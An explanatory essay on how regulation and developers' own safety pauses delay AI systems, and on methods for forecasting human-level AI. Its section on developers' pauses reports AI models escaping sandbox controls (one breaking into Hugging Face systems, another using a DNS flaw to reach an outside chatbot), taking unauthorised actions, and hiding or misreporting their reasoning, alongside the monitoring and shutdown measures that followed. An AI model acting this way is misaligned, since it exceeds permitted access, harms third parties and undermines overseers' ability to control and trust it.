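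Regulators have sometimes interrupted or delayed access to chatbots, mostly over privacy. OpenAI blocked Italian users for four weeks in April 2023 after Italy's data protection authority objected to how ChatGPT handled personal data. Google planned to launch its chatbot Bard in the European Union in mid-June 2023, but Ireland's regulator said it hadn't received the privacy information it needed. Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July, about a month late. These are among the few measurable regulatory delays to chatbots, because ChatGPT was already available in Italy and Google had set a launch date for Bard.

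China is the main exception. Since August 2023, companies there have needed a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the general public. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, after the government approved it. Regulation therefore delayed the release by at most five and a half months, and probably less, because Baidu was still improving the chatbot with invited users for much of that time.

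### How the FDA clears medical AI

The FDA regulates software according to what the seller says it is for. A general chatbot can answer a question about chest pain without review, but a company that sells the same language model as a tool for diagnosing heart attacks is selling a medical device. Some software that only advises doctors is exempt, provided the doctors can check the basis for its advice. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly.

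AI devices reach the American market by one of three routes. The targets below count only the days an application spends with the FDA, not the time a company takes to answer questions.

| Route | When it applies | What the company must show | FDA's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already on the market | The new device is as safe and effective as the old one | 90 days |
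| De Novo | The device is new in kind but not high-risk | Its benefits outweigh its risks, and general rules can control those risks | 150 days |
| Premarket approval | The device is high-risk | It is safe and effective, usually on evidence from clinical trials | 180 days, or 320 if outside experts advise |

By the end of 2025, the FDA's public list of AI devices had more than 1,300 entries, about three quarters of them for radiology. Well over 90 percent came through the 510(k) route, which typically takes four or five months in total.

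The evidence is also quicker to gather than for a drug, whose human trials take about a decade. A company with software that finds bleeding in brain scans can run it on stored scans and compare the results with specialists' answers, without waiting for patients to recover or fall ill. This test shows whether the software reads scans correctly, but not whether patients do better when doctors use it.

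IDx-DR was the first AI device the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the result. It looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its maker tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. It correctly identified 87 percent of those with more than mild disease and about 90 percent of those with mild disease or none. The company applied in January 2018, and the FDA authorised the device about three months later, on 11 April.

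Regulatory clearance hasn't been enough for medical AI to take over a profession. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. The FDA has since cleared hundreds of radiology products, and hospitals still need radiologists. Slow reviews can explain little of why the forecast was wrong. Most of the products look for one or a few conditions, while a radiologist has to notice anything wrong, talk to doctors and perform procedures. Technical limits were the first obstacle, though a product that replaced the radiologist entirely would also face a harder review than these did.

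### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a much broader system, MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents act like a panel of doctors. They question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis, and the system weighs what each test is likely to reveal against its cost.

In Microsoft's benchmark, an AI model simulates the patient. It holds the file of a real case and reveals a fact only when the diagnostician asks for it. Microsoft's diagnostic tool, MAI-DxO, was right in 83 percent of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Physicians were right in 22 percent without reference materials and 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

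The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage. Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that they were generalists working alone, while hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams. This weakens the claim that the system is better than a hospital, but the system still did much better than the kind of doctor most patients see first, even on the emergency cases, where the gap was smaller.

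*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) had already reported accuracy of up to 85 percent on cases from the same journal by June 2025, sixteen months before the paper appeared in *Science*. Microsoft has now arranged with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to study real patients. 박 reports that the study has begun, while EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) describes it as planned.

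The hospital study matters because the simulation leaves out much of what makes diagnosis difficult. Real patients forget symptoms, test results come late, and many people who arrive at an emergency department have nothing seriously wrong. A system good at finding rare diseases could do harm by looking for them in everyone. Doctors may also follow wrong advice or ignore right advice. Researchers would first have to run the system alongside ordinary care and check its suggestions, then compare outcomes for patients whose doctors used it with outcomes for those whose doctors did not.

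Whether MAI-DxO needs the FDA's permission depends on how Microsoft sells it. A version that gives a doctor a list of possibilities, with reasons the doctor can check, might fall under the exemption. A version that diagnosed emergency patients by itself would need authorisation, probably through the De Novo route, because nothing like it is on the market. Hospitals would also have to decide who is responsible for its mistakes, and insurers would have to decide whether to pay for it.

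The system will probably change before anyone finishes this work. Сизов notes that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with the best results from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The FDA can approve a plan for future changes along with a device, so the company needn't reapply for each change. It is unclear whether such a plan could cover replacing the whole language model. If it couldn't, each upgrade would require another application, and patients might get a system built on outdated models.

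Nobody yet knows how long it will take to test and approve AI systems. The official review of IDx-DR took three months, which suggests that review could be short compared with the hospital studies, but that device was used to answer only one question about one disease.

### AI laws in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Developers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. They don't need permission to release a model, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them, and it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

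The act is stricter about "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and many medical devices. Suppliers must check such a system against the act's requirements before selling it. They can usually do this themselves, but medical devices often need an outside certifier. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and a year later for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and in May 2026 negotiators agreed to move the dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Any delay these duties cause to AI systems is therefore still only expected.

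No American federal law requires approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. The nearest thing to a general AI safety law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents. California can fine developers that break these rules, but the act doesn't let officials refuse a release. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have prohibited the release of a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe.

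Two Senate bills introduced in September 2025 would change federal oversight of AI in opposite ways. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill would require developers of the largest models to take part in government testing. A company that released a model without doing so would pay at least $1 million a day. The government could therefore keep a model off the market if its developer refused to cooperate, but the bill doesn't set a standard that the model must pass. Ted Cruz's bill would let companies apply for waivers from existing federal rules, two years at a time. It would give the government no new power to block a release, and it could allow some uses that now need approval to start sooner.

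If Congress required testing before release, the delay would depend on details such as the number of testers and whether they had a deadline. Drug reviews became about six or seven months shorter when the FDA got money for more staff and agreed to deadlines. A testing office for AI could cause a long queue even if its standard were not strict.

### Developers' own pauses

In 2026 the best-documented delays to the strongest models came from the companies that made them.

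| Date in 2026 | What the developer held back | Length |
|---|---|---|
| After July incidents | Anthropic: riskier parts of the training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI: release of its Astra model | At most five weeks |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: part of the training of its next model | Two weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
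| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended when announced |

Most of these followed an incident in July. During a test of hacking skills, an OpenAI research model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) describes the incident in detail. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its next model for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes new rules that require staff to stop the run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

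Anthropic had disclosed three incidents of its own in July. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it stopped some hacking tests and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by September.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed Astra because of the model's own hacking ability and voluntarily told the White House. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level, meaning that, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards.

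Astra was on the market by 11 September, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described its launch. OpenAI hadn't announced a release date before the delay, so the delay lasted at most five weeks. By then demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power.

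A smaller escape led to the September pause. An agent in a training exercise used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours. During the pause, the company looked for the cause and added two independent barriers. It now has a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

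The next delay came after OpenAI assessed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at completing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour.

The delay in a model's release need not equal the total length of its training pauses. A two-week pause in reinforcement learning may delay release by less than two weeks if staff use the time for evaluations they would have done later. A pause can also delay release by more than its own length if it exposes a problem that takes months to fix. OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run in August, and measuring the effect would require knowing when the model would otherwise have been ready.

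### Reviews before release

OpenAI has also made testing a regular part of its process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. 日本時事新聞 explains that staff first work with the model in isolation, then use it for ordinary work, where it can access the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI runs more tests before a public release, and outsiders also test the most capable models.

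OpenAI wants to extend this to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document why a major reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, and says AI is harder to analyse because new behaviour appears as models become more capable.

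These reviews resemble the FDA's in some ways, but the developer makes the final decision. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommended safeguards, the company's leaders could accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversaw the leaders. In November 2026 four outside organisations began assessing models and safeguards from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work should make problems harder to overlook, though it isn't official approval.

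Companies can also withdraw voluntary rules. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's August pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that the aim should be "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, whether companies take it by choice or because they have to. On that view, nobody can know in advance how long the delay will last, because it depends on what the tests find.

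By November some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that any amount of testing would be enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. They also said that in tests the models had been difficult or impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to stop training new models.

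The sources were anonymous and may have been more worried than their colleagues. But in their replies, OpenAI acknowledged that its new safety requirements might slow releases, and Anthropic acknowledged that it might hold releases back even if doing so hurt the company.

### Use inside the company

A model can do important work long before the public can use it. A developer can give a new model to its own researchers without product approval, and the model can write code, run experiments or prove theorems as soon as it works well enough. An unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. OpenAI has described setting a team of 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The model that broke into Hugging Face was a research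 model that OpenAI never planned to release, so it would not appear in any list of product launches.

Release dates are therefore a poor guide to when AI first became able to do something. The delay before release is partly known for older models. GPT-4 was released about seven months after its first training ended, and OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and released it almost four months later, in April 2025. OpenAI spent part of each delay improving the model, so the released version differed somewhat from the earlier one. The delay is unknown for the strongest models of late 2026. Mills reports that they are far more powerful than the public ones, but a difference in ability can't be converted into months.

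The law has begun to cover developers' internal use of their models, though it doesn't require them to get permission for it. California's act requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and European law, applies its risk assessments to some internal uses, where a model might get around human oversight.

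Employees at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The public might then benefit from a model's discoveries, or from narrower products built with its help, without using the model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the risks begin in training. The July break-in, which happened during an internal test, supports this.

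## What the past record and approval delay imply for AI forecasts

The record of past forecasts of uploading and molecular assemblers may lead someone to discount every forecast of human-level AI. The size of the discount depends mostly on which past technologies they compare AI with. Another argument is that even if AI arrives on time, testing and approval will delay its effects for years, as they do with new drugs.

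### Laplace's rule

AI fits several reference classes, and a forecaster can get an encouraging or a discouraging base rate depending on which one she chooses. AI is a computing technology, and about 80 percent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication came true on time. But enthusiasts have also repeatedly expected AI to arrive in about twenty years, as they did with the assembler, which nobody has built.

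Laplace's rule of succession seems to avoid the choice, because it uses only AI's own history. Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Applying it to AI means treating each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assuming that every value of that chance was equally likely before the first trial. After *n* years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2).

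Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. AI research began as a field in 1956, so there had been 64 years without success by the end of 2020, and the chance for the next year was 1/66. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years was

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

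or about 80 percent, which leaves a 20 percent chance of success by 2036.

Applying the rule to other technologies shows how much it leaves out. Nobody has built a molecular assembler in the forty years since Drexler's book, so the rule gives a 20 percent chance of one in the next ten years. It gives human-level AI only 12 percent, because people have been trying and failing to build it for seventy years. The rule rates assemblers as more likely than AI only because people started trying to build them later.

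It also gives absurd results at the start of a project. In 1956 it would have given human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. With monthly instead of yearly trials, the ten-year chance would have been 99 percent.

### Davidson's prior

Davidson fixed this by replacing the initial 50 percent with a much lower chance based on other technologies. In the simplest version of his model, a first-year chance of 1/*N* falls to 1/(*N* + *n*) after *n* years of failure. Laplace's rule is the special case where *N* is 2. Davidson called the result a "semi-informative prior", an initial estimate that uses some knowledge about similar projects but none about how close researchers are to success.

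He used four reference classes to estimate the first-year chance.

| Reference class | Evidence | Chance in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven past successes took a median of 75 years | About 1/300, and possibly as high as 1/50 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | Below 1/130 |
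| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | He assumed ten, and expected less than half of one to arrive per decade | Below 1/100 |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open conjectures is solved per year | About 1/170 |

Davidson thought all four were weak evidence. The data on conjectures were the best, but he thought solving a conjecture was the least like building human-level AI. The base rate for conjectures also comes from human mathematicians, so it may no longer hold even for mathematics now that AI helps prove theorems.

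Davidson settled on 1/300, which gives a 4 percent chance of human-level AI by 2036. But counting years treats 1960 the same as 2020, when far more people worked on AI with far better computers. The chance rises to 8 percent if a trial is instead a fixed percentage increase in the total work researchers have done, and to 15 percent if it is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to develop AI. He combined these approaches, allowed for the possibility that human-level AI is impossible, and reached a central estimate of 8 percent by 2036. He found anything from 1 to 18 percent plausible.

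In his model, decades of failure are little reason to become much more pessimistic. After 64 years of failure, the annual chance of success falls only from 1/300 to 1/364. Someone who expected a project to take centuries shouldn't be surprised that it hasn't succeeded after a few decades. Simon's 1965 forecast was badly wrong, but its failure is better evidence about Simon's judgement than about how long AI will take.

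A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the model, objected that it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial" of human-level AI, let alone give it a probability. This is a fair criticism of the model as a description of research, which doesn't consist of independent attempts. Davidson addressed this kind of objection by testing models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The chances were much lower in these models in the early years, but after a few decades the annual chances were within a factor of two of those in his original model.

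A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same method should work for mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. Applying it to such projects is a useful check, because a method that gives every ambitious project a good chance will predict far more breakthroughs than we would expect from history. Davidson tried to prevent this with his third reference class, though he had little confidence in the exact limit it gave.

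### Whether AI belongs with uploading and assemblers

There is a serious case for grouping the three technologies, because Moravec, Kurzweil and Drexler each made forecasts about more than one of them, often using the same trends in computing. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Biological Anchors" model, which put human-level AI at around 2050, relies on estimates of the brain's computing power, like Moravec's forecast. Sarma and colleagues point out that those estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and that nobody has shown that matching the brain's computing power is enough to match its abilities. Uploading has not been achieved, even though the computing power forecast for it now exists.

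AI may also lack something that more computing power won't provide. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world and the ability to plan. If he is right, today's systems may be like the roundworm's wiring diagram, an impressive achievement that leaves the hardest part undone. Training data may also run short. One estimate is that between 2026 and 2032, language models will have used up the high-quality public text written by people.

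One argument against grouping AI forecasts with uploading forecasts is that AI researchers can measure what their systems do, as well as the computing power they use. Sarma and colleagues report that the length of the software tasks AI agents complete half the time, as measured by METR, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Uploading forecasts extended a trend in computing power, which is only an input. Uploading has no similar record of steadily improving results, since nobody has emulated even a worm.

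AI also has far more money behind it. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. The most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. A lack of effort is therefore unlikely to delay AI as it probably delayed assemblers. But the spending isn't independent evidence that human-level AI is near, because the companies that spend the most also make some of the boldest forecasts, and each may be spending mainly to avoid falling behind.

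Finally, people already use and pay for AI, so a company can sell this year's model and use the income to build the next one. Assemblers had no useful products along the way, so every stage of the research would have needed funders willing to wait for a return.

Because of these differences, the failure of uploading and assembler forecasts is weak evidence about AI. But the differences don't show that human-level AI will arrive on any particular date. The trend in task length could slow, and the tasks METR measures are easier to score than most work. LeCun's objection would still matter even if AI were in a reference class of its own.

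### Evidence about present systems

A base rate is most useful to someone who knows little else about a case. New drugs usually spend about ten years in human trials. But by 10 November 2020, the trial of the Pfizer vaccine had already shown that it worked, so the ten-year figure was useless for predicting when a regulator would authorize it. Britain did so about three weeks later.

Bayes' rule combines a base rate with direct evidence by multiplying the initial odds by how much more likely the evidence would be if the forecast were true than if it were false. Davidson's 8 percent corresponds to odds of 0.087. If AI's present abilities were ten times as likely in a world where human-level AI arrives by 2036 as in a world where it doesn't, the odds would rise to 0.87, a probability of 47 percent.

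| Initial probability | Evidence 3 times as likely | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 23% |
| 8% | 21% | 47% | 72% |
| 18% | 40% | 69% | 87% |

These figures only illustrate the method, because nobody has measured how strong the evidence is. The initial probabilities should also be a little lower now, since six of Davidson's sixteen years have passed. The table shows that moderately strong evidence can change an estimate more than the choice between starting from 8 or 18 percent does. But a very low starting point still matters, because somebody who starts at 1 percent needs much stronger evidence to reach even odds.

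Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI was to human level. In 2021 he thought this made his estimates for the next few years too high, because the best systems were far less capable than people. By late 2026 the omission probably makes them too low. AI systems now complete software tasks that take professionals hours and have helped to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. How much this should raise the estimates depends on whether AI systems can also learn the parts of ordinary jobs that are harder to measure, and we can't learn that from assemblers. The old forecasts are still a good reason to give a wide range of dates.

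### When only part of a process gets faster

We could correctly forecast when human-level AI will arrive and still not know when people will feel its effects. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

A simple formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process:

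*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that the part took, *k* is how many times faster that part becomes, and *S* is how many times faster the whole process becomes. Suppose a drug needs three years of discovery, six years of trials and one year of official review. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, then *p* is 0.3, *k* is 10, and *S* is 1/(0.7 + 0.03), or about 1.37. The whole process then takes 7.3 years instead of ten. Instant discovery would save only another 0.3 years.

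| Discovery | Trials | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 years | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.3 | 6 | 1 | 7.3 |
| 0.3 | 6 | None | 6.3 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 4.3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 |

Once discovery is fast, the length of the trials matters most. Halving them saves three years, while abolishing the review saves one. The table doesn't show how much of the trial time is regulatory delay. Regulation would account for four of the 7.3 years if half the trial time existed only because of legal requirements, and for at most one if none of it did.

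AI could help patients without shortening the wait for any one drug, which is what the formula gives. About 8 percent of drugs that enter human trials reach the market. If AI chose better candidates and raised this to 24 percent, the same number of trials would produce three times as many drugs. More effective drugs also need smaller trials. Doubling a drug's effect typically cuts the number of patients needed to about a quarter, because a larger effect is easier to distinguish from random variation. But a smaller trial may still take as long, because doctors who need to know whether patients are well after a year have to follow them for a year.

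### Uploading after human-level AI

Uploading shows how testing can take time even when no regulator is involved. A 2026 estimate assumes that AI far better than any human researcher already exists, and asks how quickly it could emulate a human brain. Three jobs would have to happen mostly in sequence:

- **Learning how neurons update (3 to 12 months).** Researchers need to know how cells change as a brain learns. Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes one to three months to mature before experiments can begin, and at least one more batch would probably be needed to check the results.
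- **Testing on mice (2 to 4 months).** Researchers scan a mouse's brain, emulate it and compare its behaviour with the animal's.
- **Scanning a human brain (2 to 4 months).** This includes preparing the tissue, photographing it and reconstructing the connections.

Added together, these take between 7 and 20 months. By this estimate, about six months is very optimistic and more than a year is realistic. Buying more microscopes can shorten the scanning, but not the time neurons take to grow. Scanning a human brain in one year would need about 16,000 microscopes, and scanning it in three months would need about 64,000.

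A careful team would want the mouse tests and the second batch of neurons for validation even if no law required them. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that failed to record an important molecule couldn't scan the same brain again. Small errors in the rules for learning might show up only as a gradual change in personality or memory. A few months of tests on mice couldn't rule out a problem that takes years to appear, so a cautious team might test monkeys first, which would take longer.

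The whole schedule is speculative because nobody knows how many neuron measurements would be enough, but it is still useful as a lower limit. Even with almost unlimited intelligence and billions of dollars, uploading would take months of growing cells, scanning and testing.

### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology to happen within 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. This AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and could run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026. He doesn't expect intelligence to remove every obstacle, because experiments take time, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits change slowly.

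His optimism rests on how he thinks biology advances. He thinks roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, accounts for more than half of all progress. He argues that a small number of talented researchers make most of these discoveries and that many could have come years earlier, so AI could make them at least ten times as often.

CRISPR, one of his examples, supports the part about discovery but not a tenfold speed-up overall. Biologists knew about the bacterial system from the 1980s, but by his account it took 25 years for anyone to realize that it could be used for general gene editing. The first medicine took another 11.5 years. If the discovery had taken a tenth of the time and the rest had stayed the same, the total would have fallen from 36.5 years to 14, making the whole process about 2.6 times as fast.

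Amodei expects trials to become faster too. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. For drugs that work very well, he considers about a year from start to finish realistic. If so, researchers could make several attempts in a row within his 5 to 10 years. But Casgevy, the CRISPR medicine, worked for 29 of 31 patients and still took almost five years from the first trial patient to approval. At that pace, three attempts in a row would take nearly fifteen years.

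He also thinks regulators arguably should have approved the COVID-19 vaccines in about two months. The FDA wanted two months of safety data after the second dose, so approving them that quickly would have meant accepting much less evidence about side effects. That might have been worthwhile in a pandemic, but it is harder to justify for an ordinary drug.

The boldest item on Amodei's list is doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. Ten years is too short to confirm that directly. Amodei acknowledges that researchers would need reliable biological signs of ageing that they could measure quickly, and validating those signs would also take time. His forecast is more plausible for discoveries than for treatments in wide use. He excludes mind uploading from his 5-to-10-year forecast, citing technical and social obstacles, although the 2026 estimate suggests that a determined project could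 be much faster.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, because owners first had to redesign buildings, reorganize work and retrain staff.

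They think adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They had studied about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most used statistical methods that were decades old. Epic, a software company, sold a more complex tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. The tool took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

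Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation often enforces limits that safety would require anyway. The sepsis tool fits that view, because its problem was poor validation, and faster approval wouldn't have made it work. Self-driving cars fit too, since companies missed their dates even in states that had already given permission. But Narayanan and Kapoor also take seriously the concern that rules for high-risk AI could become too burdensome, and they don't estimate how much of the delay the rules cause.

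Their evidence about ordinary work is less conclusive. An August 2024 survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The survey is more than two years old, and the tools can now do much longer tasks. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that even rapid growth in users proves little. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but took about another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on a given day.

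The guide also says that they expect slow effects even if AI keeps improving quickly, so a breakthrough in mathematics doesn't refute them. Some critics think "normal" is a misleading word for this view. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer* reads Narayanan as expecting something close to human-level AI within a few decades, which would be an extraordinary change even if it came gradually. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. This is the reference class problem again, because a sufficiently capable AI could help a factory owner work out how to reorganize the factory, which electric motors couldn't do.

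### Regulation and explosive growth

In a 2023 paper, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examine whether AI that can do most human work could cause explosive growth, with the world economy growing about ten times as fast as it does now. They find this plausible because companies could add AI workers much faster than the human population grows, and those workers could help produce more AI workers. They consider regulation as one of several possible obstacles but leave open how strict it would be. They don't think anyone should be highly confident that explosive growth will happen.

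The best reason to doubt that regulation would prevent rapid AI-driven growth is that a country that banned the technology would quickly fall behind those that allowed it. An economy that grew by 30 percent a year would be 3.7 times as large after five years, and falling that far behind would put a government under pressure to lift its ban. But governments have kept useful technologies illegal for years despite the lost benefits. Indian farmers still couldn't legally plant insect-resistant eggplant a decade after farmers in Bangladesh began growing it. General automation would be worth far more than the eggplant, but it could also threaten most people's jobs, so both the pressure to allow AI and the demands to restrict it could be stronger.

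The history of drug approval doesn't settle this, because drug regulators never had to decide whether to allow a technology that could replace most workers. Even without regulation, physical limits could slow growth, since AI workers would still need power stations, factories and raw materials.

### Self-improvement and the limits outside AI

The AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", expects AI to soon be capable enough to overcome most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will start improving itself, with each generation helping to build a better one. By the end of that process, arguments about what AI can't do would no longer apply.

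Amdahl's law is a reason to doubt that the cycle would be as fast as the AI's thinking. If writing code took half of the time in AI research and became ten times faster, research as a whole would be only 1.8 times faster. Experiments on large models would still take computing power and time. The speed-up could be much larger if a better AI also designed experiments that needed less of both, or made some experiments unnecessary. Outside the laboratory, though, better software can't by itself remove the many delays that come from tests on patients, construction and other people's decisions.

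Narayanan and Kapoor reject the prediction because of those outside limits, but they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself in this way. They also note that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote "AI 2027", forecast in 2021 what the next five years would look like. His predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but he accepted that his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong. He is only one forecaster, but his record shows that someone can predict AI's abilities accurately and still be wrong about its effects. "AI 2027" predicted somewhat faster progress in 2025 than actually occurred.

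The two groups set out their differences in a joint article in Asterisk in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The AI 2027 group expects AI to transform the world within a decade, possibly including factories that build things at the molecular scale. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gradual growth that followed earlier inventions. The molecular factories would revive Drexler's old forecast, except that AI would do the research that governments never paid for. AI could speed up the design work, but someone would still have to build and test the first machines.

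In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, make AI companies disclose more, and spread power among more companies and countries. Drug approval delays a product after a company has developed it, but this plan would delay development itself. If governments agreed to the plan and could enforce it, forecasts of when superintelligence could exist would depend on politics as well as technology.

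### Disagreements about capability and deployment

| Position | When the capability arrives | How quickly it has large effects | What regulation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Perhaps as early as 2026 | 5 to 10 years in biology | Slows trials, though less for very effective treatments |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No date | Decades | Often enforces limits that safety requires |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Several decades, in Erdil's view | Could be very fast once AI can do most work | Could prevent explosive growth, but nobody knows how strict it will be |
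| AI Futures Project | Self-improvement within 2 to 10 years of its reply | Within a decade | Little after deployment begins, but a lot if it slows development |

Erdil disagrees with Amodei and the AI Futures Project mainly about when AI will reach human level. He expects it much later than they do, but he does not necessarily expect its effects to be slow once it exists. If AI completes longer tasks and does a growing share of AI research, that would support the earlier dates.

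Amodei disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about deployment. They could all agree that an AI is better than any biologist and still expect its discoveries to reach patients at very different speeds. The best evidence would be how long highly effective AI-designed drugs spend in trials, how many working hours people use AI for, and what they use it to do. Sarma and colleagues warn that national productivity figures may not resolve this disagreement for a long time, because a small effect now is consistent both with AI that changes little and with AI that starts slowly, as electricity did.

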